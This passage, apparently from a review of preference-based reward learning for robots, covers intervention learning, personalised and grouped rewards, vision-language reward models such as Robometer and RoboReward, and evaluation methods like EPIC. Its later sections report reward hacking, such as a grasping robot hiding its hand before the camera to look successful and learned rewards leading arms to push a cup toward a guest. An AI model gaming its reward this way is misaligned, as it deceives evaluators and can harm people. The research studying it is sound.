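*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends this preference to states the robot has not yet reached. Before the robot acts, a program predicts where it will be over the next second if it keeps repeating the same action. The person sees the predicted path and takes over if it leads to trouble. The method then assumes that the person's action is better than the robot's, both in the current state and in the next $L$ predicted states. If $L$ is 4 and the arm makes ten decisions a second, one takeover also teaches the robot what to do in four positions even closer to the guest's face, without the arm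 having to reach them.

The method trains the policy without a reward model, by making the person's action more probable than the rejected one. The loss has the same form as Contrastive Preference Learning's loss for one-step clips. A second loss trains the policy to imitate what the person did after taking over.

$L$ must be large enough for the training data to include the dangerous states ahead, but if it is too large, the assumption becomes doubtful, because a gentle turn that avoids the guest now may be far too gentle half a second later. In the driving tests, performance peaked at $L = 4$.

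With a real person supervising a simulated car, the policy reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, of which the person drove 2,900. The best of the earlier methods, Proxy Value Propagation, reached 46% and needed the person to drive 4,900 steps. Further driving tests, with a trained network in place of the person, show which parts of the method mattered:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
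| With a simple physics formula to predict the path | 78% |
| Imitation only, without preferences | 42% |
| Preferences only, without imitation | 4% |
| Random actions in place of the rejected ones | 38% |

The robot evidently needs to know what the person rejected as well as what they did instead. The good result with a physics formula is encouraging, since a real robot has no perfect simulator to predict what will happen. But every test was in simulation, the two robot-arm tasks had no human supervisor, and the method assumes that the person always knows the right correction.

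### The seconds before a correction

The timing of a person's correction may also be informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections that 120 people made to a real seven-jointed arm as it picked up and placed objects. Each correction provides two sets of comparisons. For the period after the intervention, the corrected path counts as better than the robot's planned path. For the period before it, the researchers try assuming either that the robot's behaviour got worse at every step until the person stepped in, or that it improved to a peak and then got worse.

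The preference model applies the cumulative normal distribution to the difference in value between two states. An intervention two seconds into a run yields about 20 comparisons between neighbouring moments before it, and another 30 if the computer matches the corrected and planned paths at 30 points. All of these comparisons come from one decision to step in, so they aren't 50 independent opinions.

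Wang and Fitzgerald test whether the learned values help identify where the person wanted the object to go and predict how soon that person will intervene. Lower numbers are better in both columns. The goal error measures how far the predicted probabilities of possible goals are from a target centred on the true goal.

| What counts as better | Goal error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
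| Corrected path over planned path, at 30 points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Each moment over the next, until the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rising to a peak, then falling | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

People's actions after stepping in best predicted their goal, while events beforehand best predicted when they would step in. Combining the two worked well on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

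Surprisingly, the steady decline did better than the peak. If the arm carries the cup perfectly for three seconds and then swings at a guest, a steady decline implies that every moment of the perfect carry was worse than the one before. A robot trained on such values might learn to avoid good behaviour that happened to come before a mistake. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't train a policy, so nobody knows whether this would happen. The values also don't come from the corrections alone, because the training used the true goals.

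### Who loses when one reward stands for a group?

Ruth and Tom can still disagree when the criteria are clear and their reasons are honest. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice on which people split 51% to 49%. Choosing the majority's option every time leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time, while choosing each option in proportion to its support leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

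Reinforcement learning usually produces the first outcome. If 60% of people prefer a fast carry to a slow one, the fitted reward for the fast carry may be only slightly higher, but a policy that maximises reward will choose it every time, even though 40% of people prefer the slow one.

Barreto and colleagues instead learn a set of *reward features* that all users share, and a personal weight for each feature:

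$$r_{\text{user}}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(s,a)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is an output of a network trained on many people's comparisons, labelled by who made them. For a new user, the network stays fixed and the computer fits only that user's weights on the $\phi_i$, which is ordinary logistic regression.

Suppose the features turn out to be speed and safety, and Ruth's sister Ada answers ten questions. In four of them, one carry is a point faster and the two are equally safe, and she picks the faster one three times. In the other six, one carry is a point safer and the two are equally fast, and she picks the safer one five times. The weights that fit her answers best are

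$$w_{\text{speed}} = \log\frac{3}{1} \approx 1.10 \qquad\qquad w_{\text{safety}} = \log\frac{5}{1} \approx 1.61$$

We can now predict her answer to a new question. If one carry is a point faster but a point less safe than the other, the difference in reward is 1.10 − 1.61 = −0.51, so she has a 38% chance of picking it. If it is two points faster and a point less safe, her chance of picking it rises to 64%.

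Ten answers give an unreliable estimate. If Ada had answered one of the first four questions differently, so that her choices split evenly, her weight for speed would be zero. If she had picked the faster carry all four times, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, so in practice the computer needs a penalty on large weights.

The experiments used language-model responses instead of robots, and most of the users were simulated, with randomly chosen preferences. With ten answers from each new user, the method predicted about 70% of their preferences correctly. When an ordinary reward model was trained without a record of who answered, fitting personal weights to its features worked no better than using one reward for everyone. This suggests that developers need to record who answered from the start, because they may not be able to personalise the model afterwards.

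Mathematical results also support asking many people. If the number of raters is fixed, some error remains however many questions each of them answers, because those raters may not represent everyone else. For a fixed total number of answers, the theoretical guarantee is strongest when each answer comes from a newly sampled person.

*Variational preference learning*, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues proposed in 2024, describes each user with a short list of numbers inferred from their answers. The reward model takes this list as an additional input, so the user's tastes can affect the reward in more complicated ways than a weighted sum allows. For users in the training data, Barreto and colleagues found an accuracy of 61.6% for reward features, compared with a published 61.5% for the variational method. The comparison is rough because they had to reconstruct the test conditions.

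### A few rewards for many people

Training a separate policy for every user makes safety testing difficult. A company with 10,000 customers would have 10,000 policies to test, and medical devices such as powered exoskeletons need evidence that their software is safe. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts users into a small number of groups and trains one reward model and one policy for each group. The company chooses the number of groups.

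Their method, PREC, asks users to call single clips good or bad instead of comparing two. It works as follows:

1. A network learns from everyone's recordings to predict how each action changes the robot's state. This step ignores the labels, so mistaken labels can't affect it.
2. The computer assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels.
3. It retrains each group's reward model, giving full weight to the group's members and a small weight to everyone else, so that a tiny group doesn't overfit to a few answers.
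4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then trains a policy for each group.

For example, suppose one group's reward model gives a user's three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another's gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.504 and 0.12. If the groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to the first is 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.12), or about 81%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and running robots, with 30 scripted users who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and speed. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips. With error-free labels, PREC with three or five groups gave higher average satisfaction than a single shared reward, variational preference learning or a separate reward for each user. It also did best for the least satisfied 30% of users. These results mostly held when simulated mistakes changed 16%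 or 28% of the labels.

Separate rewards did worse because 50 labels are too few to learn one well. With more labels per person, separate rewards could do as well or better. The users were programs whose tastes were weighted sums of three known qualities, and real people's tastes may not fall into such convenient groups.

Grouping users doesn't serve everyone well. On a scale from 0 to 1, average satisfaction with the four-legged Ant robot was 0.47 across the tests with two, three and five groups, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%. For the running robot HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.80 and 0.57. People with unusual tastes still get a policy designed mainly for others, and an average over all users doesn't show this.

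Some of the people a robot affects are never asked what they prefer. Tom may want his coffee quickly and care little about how close the arm comes to his guests, and a personal reward model would learn those priorities. Barreto and colleagues point out that designers can add hand-written features for agreed standards such as safety. For a robot that works around guests, it would make sense to fix the weight on their safety and learn only the other weights from the owner's answers.

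## Can one reward model serve many robots and tasks?

A single reward model can now roughly score how much of an instruction a robot has completed, across many robots and tasks. Robots have learned real tasks from these scores without new human labels. But the scores mainly measure whether the task gets done, and there is little evidence that they reflect how people want it done.

Most of the reward models in earlier sections were small networks trained from scratch for a single task. If the coffee arm then had to load a dishwasher, the annotators had to start labelling again. A general reward model takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the table", and returns a score. It doesn't need joint angles, so it can in principle score any robot that a camera can see. It builds on a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text what cups and tables look like.

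### Letting a model answer the comparisons

The simplest way to use a vision-language model is as the annotator. RL-VLM-F (2024) shows the model images from two runs and asks which is closer to the goal, then trains a separate reward model for each task on the answers.

*Robometer* checks how often such answers are right. The researchers gave RL-VLM-F's question to GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, for 500 pairs of runs from each of six collections, showing it only the last frame of each run. It picked the better run 55.5% of the time when the runs differed in quality, and the run that matched the instruction 65.1% of the time when they showed different tasks. It could also answer that there was no difference, and if those answers counted as wrong, the figures aren't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing.

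If the errors were random, a reward model trained on labels this poor would still learn a small gap, about 0.22, between the total rewards of the better and worse runs. Consistent errors would skew what it learns, as they do when human annotators make them.

The result depends heavily on the test. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had the same GPT-5 mini compare videos of runs, and it agreed with human labels on 82.4% of pairs. Many of those pairs probably compared a complete run with a shortened version of it, which is easy to judge, so we can't tell how much seeing the whole video helped. It should help with some questions, such as whether the arm swung a full cup past someone's face before putting it on the table, because the final scene looks the same either way.

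### How Robometer works

The Robometer model gets most of its comparisons from simple rules. Its training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. That count overstates the number of separate runs. It can include several camera views of the same run, and 34,098 long recordings of one two-armed robot became 216,911 entries because the researchers also counted the shorter steps within them. About 140,000 entries come from collections that mix good and bad runs, and nearly three quarters of those entries are simulated.

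The videos of people include 37,030 clips of kitchen work. In early trials, training on this collection alone helped the model predict rewards for robots, but training on another collection of human videos didn't. The researchers suspect the kitchen clips helped because the kitchens were varied and cluttered.

The underlying vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, has four billion weights. It processes a sequence of *tokens*, which are lists of numbers standing for pieces of text or images. The sequence consists of the instruction, eight frames from the first video with a *progress token* inserted after each, a separator, eight frames from the second video, and one *preference token*, in that order. Each token can draw only on what comes before it, so the fifth progress token depends on the instruction and the first five frames, while the preference token can draw on both videos.

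Three small networks turn these tokens into predictions, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The preference loss is the cross-entropy for predicting which video better follows the instruction. If the model gives the better video an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22.

The progress loss applies to the first video. For an expert demonstration, the target rises with time, so the fifth of eight frames has a target of 5/8 = 0.625. The model spreads its prediction over ten bins between 0 and 1. If the two bins nearest the target are centred at 0.55 and 0.65, the target puts 25% on the first and 75% on the second. A model that gives those bins 20% and 50% has a loss of 0.92. The robot's reward is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

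The success loss measures how well the model predicts whether the robot has finished. If the model gives an unfinished run a 10% chance of being finished, the loss is 0.11. In practice, the loss gives more weight to finished frames, which are rare. The three losses for this frame add up to 1.25.

People who record demonstrations often leave the camera running after the job is done, which would teach the model that a finished task is only 90% complete. The researchers watched ten runs from each source and set a cut-off after which progress counts as 100%. In some sources, the end times varied too much to set one. The model can still learn from comparisons of those runs, which is one advantage over training on progress alone.

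Robometer uses its progress score as the reward and predicts preferences with a separate output. Its rewards therefore don't need to add up to totals that explain each choice, as they do in most of the reward models in earlier sections. Comparisons affect the reward only by changing the large network that both outputs share. The researchers also tried the Bradley-Terry formula, but it ranked runs much less accurately. They argue that their version works better because the network can process both videos together instead of scoring each alone.

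### Making pairs without annotators

The computer forms pairs in three ways, here with the coffee arm as the example:

1. It pairs two runs with the same instruction and different outcomes. A carry that delivers the coffee beats one that drops the cup. Where people had already scored partial progress, the run with the higher score wins.
2. It pairs runs of different tasks and keeps one instruction. If the instruction is "put the cup on the table", a video of the arm doing that beats a video of it wiping the counter, however well it wipes. The wiping video also gets a progress target of 0 throughout. Half of these pairs come from a single source, so that the model can't find the answer just by recognising the room.
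3. It takes one successful video and plays part of it backwards. The arm carries the cup towards the table and then appears to take it back to the counter. The forward version wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversed part.

The third way, reversing videos, takes the least effort and mattered most. Leaving out reversed videos lowered the ranking score on new scenes from 0.64 to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without pairs with different tasks and 0.59 without pairs with different outcomes.

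### What the comparisons add

That ranking score is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The researchers calculated it on runs that they had recorded themselves at three universities and labelled as failed, suboptimal or successful. (Their text counts 976 of these runs and their table 571.)

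They also measured how closely the reward follows time during successful runs, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a weak test, because a stopwatch would get a perfect score. The ablations show how little it reveals:

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences, but no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
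| Full method | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Smaller network without a vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last column is the average difference in final reward between successful and failed runs. Without the preference loss, the model's reward follows time almost perfectly but barely differs between success and failure. Adding comparisons helps a lot, even when every original run is a success. The last row shows why researchers have moved to vision-language models. The smaller network, with 500 million weights, was trained on the same million trajectories but ranked new runs no better than chance.

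The main claims are a 14% gain in rank correlation and a 32% relative gain in telling successful runs from suboptimal ones. The 32% matches the tau of 0.66 given in the text, compared with 0.50 for the closest rival, a four-billion-weight version of RoboReward. The table gives a tau of 0.64, which would make the gain about 28%. The 14% seems to be the average gain over the same rival in correlation with time, across familiar and new scenes. The gain over the larger RoboReward, calculated the same way, is about 9%.

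Much of Robometer's gain over its closest rival comes from its larger training set. When Robometer learned only from RoboReward's data, its method improved tau by about 0.05 over the rival, to 0.55. The larger training set added about 0.09, raising tau to 0.64.

### Robots that learned from Robometer

The main test on a real robot used an arm with a large pretrained policy that initially succeeded in 20% of trials at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy, while Robometer supplied the rewards and detected when a run had succeeded. A person only had to reset the scene.

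The researchers subtracted 1 from the reward at every step until the model detected success. Otherwise the arm could have kept collecting reward by hovering just short of the table.

After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer, the arm succeeded in 17 of 20 trials (85%), compared with 11 (55%) when it learned from RoboReward. Luck may explain part of that gap. The difference was clearer on a harder task, which was to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then add the lid. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

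False successes may be the reason. In the training logs for the bowl task, RoboReward correctly detected 6 successes but also reported 45 that hadn't happened, often because the arm had moved the wrong object. Robometer correctly detected 18 and reported no false ones. A false success rewards the mistake and ends the run before the robot can do anything better.

Policies trained offline on Robometer's rewards, using recordings that mixed expert and clumsy runs, succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. When Robometer was used to select which stretches of an unlabelled recording to imitate, the success rate was on average 4.5 times as high as with the best alternative, though this was tested on only two tasks. It was less reliable at detecting failures, catching an average of 77% of failed runs across seven tasks and wrongly flagging 30% of successful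 ones.

### RoboReward and its constructed failures

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, train a model to watch a whole run and give it a single score at the end:

| Score | State at the end of the run |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
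| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

The choice of five progress levels followed an experiment with three simulated arm tasks, in which policies learned faster from progress scores than from a learned judgement of success or failure. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score, and they are easier for people to apply consistently.

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, which all deserve a 5, so the researchers had to construct failures. One method keeps the video but changes the instruction. A vision-language model describes a successful run, and a language model then invents instructions that the run satisfies only partly or not at all. If the video shows the arm putting a cup on the table, it might score a 3 for "put the cup on the tray" and a 1 for "wipe the table". The other method keeps the instruction but cuts the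 video short, for example while the cup is still in the air. A vision-language model then discards examples whose score doesn't fit the rubric.

The researchers also included real successes and failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that people had already scored for progress. The training set had 45,072 examples. For the benchmark, people checked the proposed score of every example and removed the examples whose scores they disagreed with. After further sampling, 2,831 remained. The labels should therefore be trustworthy, but the benchmark probably contains fewer ambiguous runs than a robot would produce in practice.

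Lee and colleagues tested 22 models by their average error in points. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. These are some of the results:

| Rank | Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward, 8 billion weights | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| 4 | RoboReward, 4 billion weights | 0.85 | 0.81 |
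| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 1.61 | 1.44 |

The ranking covers models that were available at the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy varied a lot between collections. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on one collection, with an error of 0.40, but its error on another was 1.49.

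RoboReward has an advantage on this benchmark because the same process constructed most of the failures in both its training data and the test. RoboArena is the fairer comparison because its failures are real. Training lowered the larger model's error from 0.85 to 0.77 on RoboArena, compared with 0.89 to 0.67 on the whole benchmark.

An ablation supports this. When the smaller model was trained without constructed failures, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena stayed at about 0.80. Because RoboArena covers only one type of robot, Lee and colleagues conclude that a general model needs constructed failures. They may be right, but the results would look the same if constructed failures mainly taught the model to recognise other constructed failures. Testing the model on real failures from many kinds of robot would settle the question.

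### Does a better score on the benchmark mean a better robot?

In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the robot's success. However, these reward models were mostly versions of one model from different stages of its training, and the researchers measured their accuracy on the same three tasks that the robots then learned. Using a broad benchmark to predict how well different reward models will train a robot on a new task requires more extrapolation.

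Two tasks on a real arm give some support for that step. The robot received one reward at the end of each run, and the table shows its success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion weights | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

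The two learned reward models rank in the same order as on the benchmark, but with only two there was an even chance of that. The comparison with a person is more informative. RoboReward came close on the drawer but fell 25 percentage points short on the toy, so its errors still reduced performance.

Other benchmarks can rank the same models differently. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the larger RoboReward is clearly better than the smaller one. On Robometer's new scenes, the smaller one is slightly ahead, with a tau of 0.50 against 0.47. GPT-5 mini comes second in Lee and colleagues' ranking but has a tau of only 0.19 on Robometer's scenes, where it was given a different prompt and had to estimate progress from shuffled frames. The Robometer paper attributes the difference to format, because Lee and colleagues' benchmark uses five coarse scores and tests only the end of a run. A robot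 that needs a reward every tenth of a second should probably use a model that did well on a test of progress during the run.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

A vision-language model can give run A a higher score than run B and still rate B as better when it compares the two directly. Wang, Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label RoboReward's videos both ways, by individual score and by direct comparison, and the labels contradicted each other on 20% of pairs. A model trained on both kinds of label would get conflicting information about the same runs.

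Their solution is to trust the comparisons and change the scores as little as possible. Suppose three carries, A, B and C, have scores of 4, 3 and 2, but in the comparisons B beats A and A beats C. The comparisons rank the carries C, A, B from worst to best, which puts their scores in the order 2, 4, 3. The last two scores are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 3.5, and rounds up. The new scores are 2 for C and 4 for both A and B.

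Wang and colleagues report that this removes every conflict from the training data. However, A and B are now tied even though B won the comparison, and their definition doesn't count such a tie as a conflict. They also prove that, if the comparisons are right, the edited scores before rounding are at least as close to the true scores as the original ones were. If GPT-5 mini was wrong about A and B, the edit has made a correct score wrong.

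Their four-billion-weight model also learned to judge answers to questions about the videos, as a check that it understands the scene. On an overall measure out of 100, it scored 78.0, compared with 78.1 for GPT-5 mini and 67.8 for the smaller RoboReward. Much of RoboReward's gap is unsurprising because it wasn't trained to compare runs. Training on the uncorrected labels gave 77.1. The corrected version also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning and scored 76.6 without it, so the correction may have added little accuracy. The benefit to consistency is clearer, since the model's scores and comparisons agreed on 72% of pairs, up from 65% with uncorrected labels.

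### Done, but done how?

Suppose two experts guide the coffee arm, and both runs end with a full cup on the table. One run is smooth, but the other lurches and passes close to a guest's face. Robometer's rules never pair these runs for comparison, because neither got further with the task. Both have the same progress targets, rising steadily to 1, so a lurch gets the same target as a smooth movement at the same point. RoboReward gives both runs a 5, because its rubric scores only the final state. Neither model is therefore trained to tell the runs apart, though the difference would be obvious to a guest.

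Robometer uses eight frames for every run, which stops it from treating length as a sign of quality but also removes most of the evidence of speed. In the bowl experiment, the incentive to be quick came from the hand-written penalty of 1 per step. *Robometer* also acknowledges that the model has no direct access to contact forces, so it could still give full marks to the arm that pressed too hard on a patient.

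How a robot moves does have some effect on its reward when it affects whether the task succeeds. The arm that practised with Robometer learned to stop colliding with the dish rack because the collisions had kept it from reaching the bowl. It would have no such incentive to keep away from a guest who sits still, since moving close to the guest would not stop it from finishing the task.

A user could specify in the instruction how the robot should move, for example "carry the cup slowly and keep away from people". Robometer does respond to detail. When it scored a robot making coffee, its progress estimates stalled with a brief instruction and rose steadily with one that described each step. But those details were about what to do next, and the training data contains very little about how to move. One collection has instructions such as "stir 3 times", but it contributes only 83 of the million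 trajectories.

The main comparisons with human judgement don't separate how a robot moved from how much it got done. On 1,000 examples with human ratings, Wang and colleagues' model had a rank correlation with people of 0.55 when it compared candidates and 0.42 when it scored them one at a time. The smaller RoboReward had correlations of 0.49 and 0.38. All of these are modest. Three people also judged 68 pairs of results from training with the two reward models and preferred those from Wang and colleagues' model about 69% of the time, but the results were generated videos of robots, not real movements. In Robometer's test set, "suboptimal" means that a run made some progress without finishing, so the label doesn't cover runs where the robot finished the job unpleasantly.

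A better test would compare only successful runs. For example, people would choose between two runs that each delivered a full cup of coffee, and we would check whether the model scored their choice higher. A model that had learned only to recognise task completion should do little better than chance.

The same answers could also help fix the problem, because Robometer adapts well to new data. About eight hours of further training on one graphics card, using a collection of some 11,000 robot successes and failures, raised its tau on that collection from 0.44 to 0.79. The same training gave plain Qwen3-VL a tau of only 0.07. That collection was also about success and failure, so we don't yet know whether a few hundred comparisons of manner would work as well. Torne and colleagues' freeform method needed hundreds of human-judged pairs for each task, but if a general model could already detect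 whether the coffee had arrived, its owner could use every answer to teach how it should arrive.

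## How can one tell whether the reward model has learned what people want?

No single test can show that a reward model has learned what people want. A model can predict almost every new comparison correctly and still train a robot that fails, because training takes the robot into situations that nobody compared. Researchers mainly use four tests:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
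| Accuracy on unseen comparisons | How often the model predicts people's answers about new pairs of clips | Errors about behaviour that none of the clips show |
| Correlation with the task reward, or distance from it | How closely the learned rewards match the hand-written ones | The same errors, and whatever the task reward leaves out |
| Task score of the trained policy | How well a robot trained on the model does the task | Errors that matter only when circumstances change |
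| People's judgement of the final behaviour | Whether viewers like what the robot does | Anything viewers can't see, such as force |

The task score can mislead whether it is low or high. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a low score may only mean that the reinforcement learning algorithm failed. A high score can hide a serious mistake. Suppose people like a cup best on the table, next best on the counter and least on the floor, but the model ranks the table first and the floor second. The robot will put the cup on the table and pass the test. If someone then covers the table with books, it will put the cup on the floor. Some offline benchmarks even give high scores to robots trained on meaningless rewards, as an earlier section described.

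### Right about every pair

Suppose the coffee arm moves a cup in a straight line from the counter, at 0 cm, to the table, at 100 cm. A guest sits at 130 cm. People want the cup to end up as close to 100 cm as possible, but in every recording the arm stops at the table or short of it, so the reward model learns that further is better.

| Final position of the cup | Correct score | Learned score |
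|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | −60 | −60 |
| 80 cm | −20 | −20 |
| 100 cm (table) | 0 | 0 |
| 130 cm (guest) | −30 | 30 |

The model ranks every pair of recorded carries correctly, and its scores for them correlate perfectly with the correct ones. Setting some recordings aside as a test doesn't show how the model scores carries that go past the table, because the carries in the test also end at the table or before it. The model's score at 130 cm is extrapolated from a pattern that held only up to 100 cm. Reinforcement learning maximises the score, so the arm will learn to push the cup into the guest, and a better learning algorithm is more likely to find and exploit this error.

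The model's mistake is a case of *causal confusion*, which means relying on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the data. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns a high reward by doing something people don't want. If further training keeps raising the learned reward but makes the behaviour worse, researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

### The EPIC distance

If a benchmark supplies a task reward, researchers can compare the learned reward with it without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues propose doing this with the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance instead of a plain correlation, which is unreliable because two rewards can look different and still favour the same behaviour.

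The first step removes potential shaping, the harmless redistribution of rewards described in the second section. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$, the computer calculates

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Without discounting, the formula adds the average reward for moves out of the new state, then subtracts the average for moves out of the old state and the average for all moves.

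For example, one reward gives a point for moving the cup from the counter to the table. Another gives 3 points for that and takes away 2 for moving it back. Both give 1 point for a round trip, and after the first step they are identical:

| Move | First reward | Second reward | Both after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup stays on the counter | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Counter to table | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
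| Table to counter | 0 | −2 | 0.25 |
| Cup stays on the table | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Under the second reward, moves from the counter average 1.5, moves from the table average −1, and all four average 0.25. Moving the cup to the table therefore gets 3 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves, and turns it into a distance:

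$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. The two coffee rewards have a distance of 0. Without the first step, their correlation would be 0.89 and their distance 0.24.

Gleave and colleagues prove that as the distance between two rewards approaches 0, their best policies get nearly the same return, even if the effects of actions change. This requires the collection of moves used to measure the distance to cover what those policies do. To show why, they designed a reward for a simple maze, called Mirage, that matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on random moves, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward learned from preferences was 0.069 away. But the policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with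 −5.6 for the preference reward and −5.2 for the true one. When the researchers mixed random and expert moves, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397, so they recommend using a broad collection of moves.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another weakness in EPIC. The averages in the first step can include impossible moves, such as a cup jumping across the room in a tenth of a second. A learned reward has never been fitted to such moves, so its values for them are unreliable. EPIC also requires a true reward, which no household has. Gleave and colleagues suggest replacing the true reward with one fitted to a large set of human answers, but that could also contain errors.

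### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a summary of the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a well-known case of reward hacking. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Here the error was in people's answers, because the evaluators approved of behaviour that only looked like a grasp. A reward model that learned to favour this behaviour would do well on new comparisons filmed from the same angle, and people watching the final behaviour would approve of it too. Checking whether the hand was touching the object would have revealed the error. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped evaluators judge depth.

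### 97% accurate and still wrong

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether reward models fail even with plenty of good data. They produced 324 runs of varying quality by taking policies that could already do a task and making them act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. A program compared every pair of runs by the true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons for fitting the model. They then tested the model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

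| Simulated task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The feeding robot failed in the same way as the coffee arm. Almost all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. The scratching robot turned the last part of its arm in circles near the itch.

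These failures came from the learned reward rather than the learning algorithm. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a score of 277 and the good one a score of 124, so the algorithm had succeeded in finding behaviour that scored well. This comparison is a useful check whenever researchers have an example of good behaviour.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% at feeding, but only from 0% to 1% at scratching. Larger sets of comparisons did produce a reasonable reward on a running task, where the true reward depends mainly on forward speed.

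Tien and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the strength of the motor commands, but the model also received the joints' angles and speeds. High speeds happened to go with slightly higher rewards in the data, which encouraged the spinning. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the policy dramatically. It didn't help with feeding, where the model had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.
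- **Missing inputs.** When the feeding model received no information about the food, success was 4%, compared with 97% when it did. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so it was the reward model that needed the information.
- **Wrong answers.** A program that mislabelled under 3% of pairs led to much worse policies, although accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. One model with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.
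- **Complicated conditions.** A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, had moved far enough since its last contact and didn't press too hard. The model had all the necessary measurements but couldn't learn the combination. Success rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made signal for a completed scratch.

EPIC distances also depended on where the researchers measured them. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the data used to fit them (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it in the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598). The fitting data was already a mixture of expert and random actions, much like the mixture that exposed Mirage, so broad data doesn't guarantee a reliable distance.

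These experiments show that high accuracy isn't enough. But they can't show how often real annotators' answers lead to such failures, because a program gave all the answers. In the main tests, it also gave them all before the policy started training.

### When success and failure both rise

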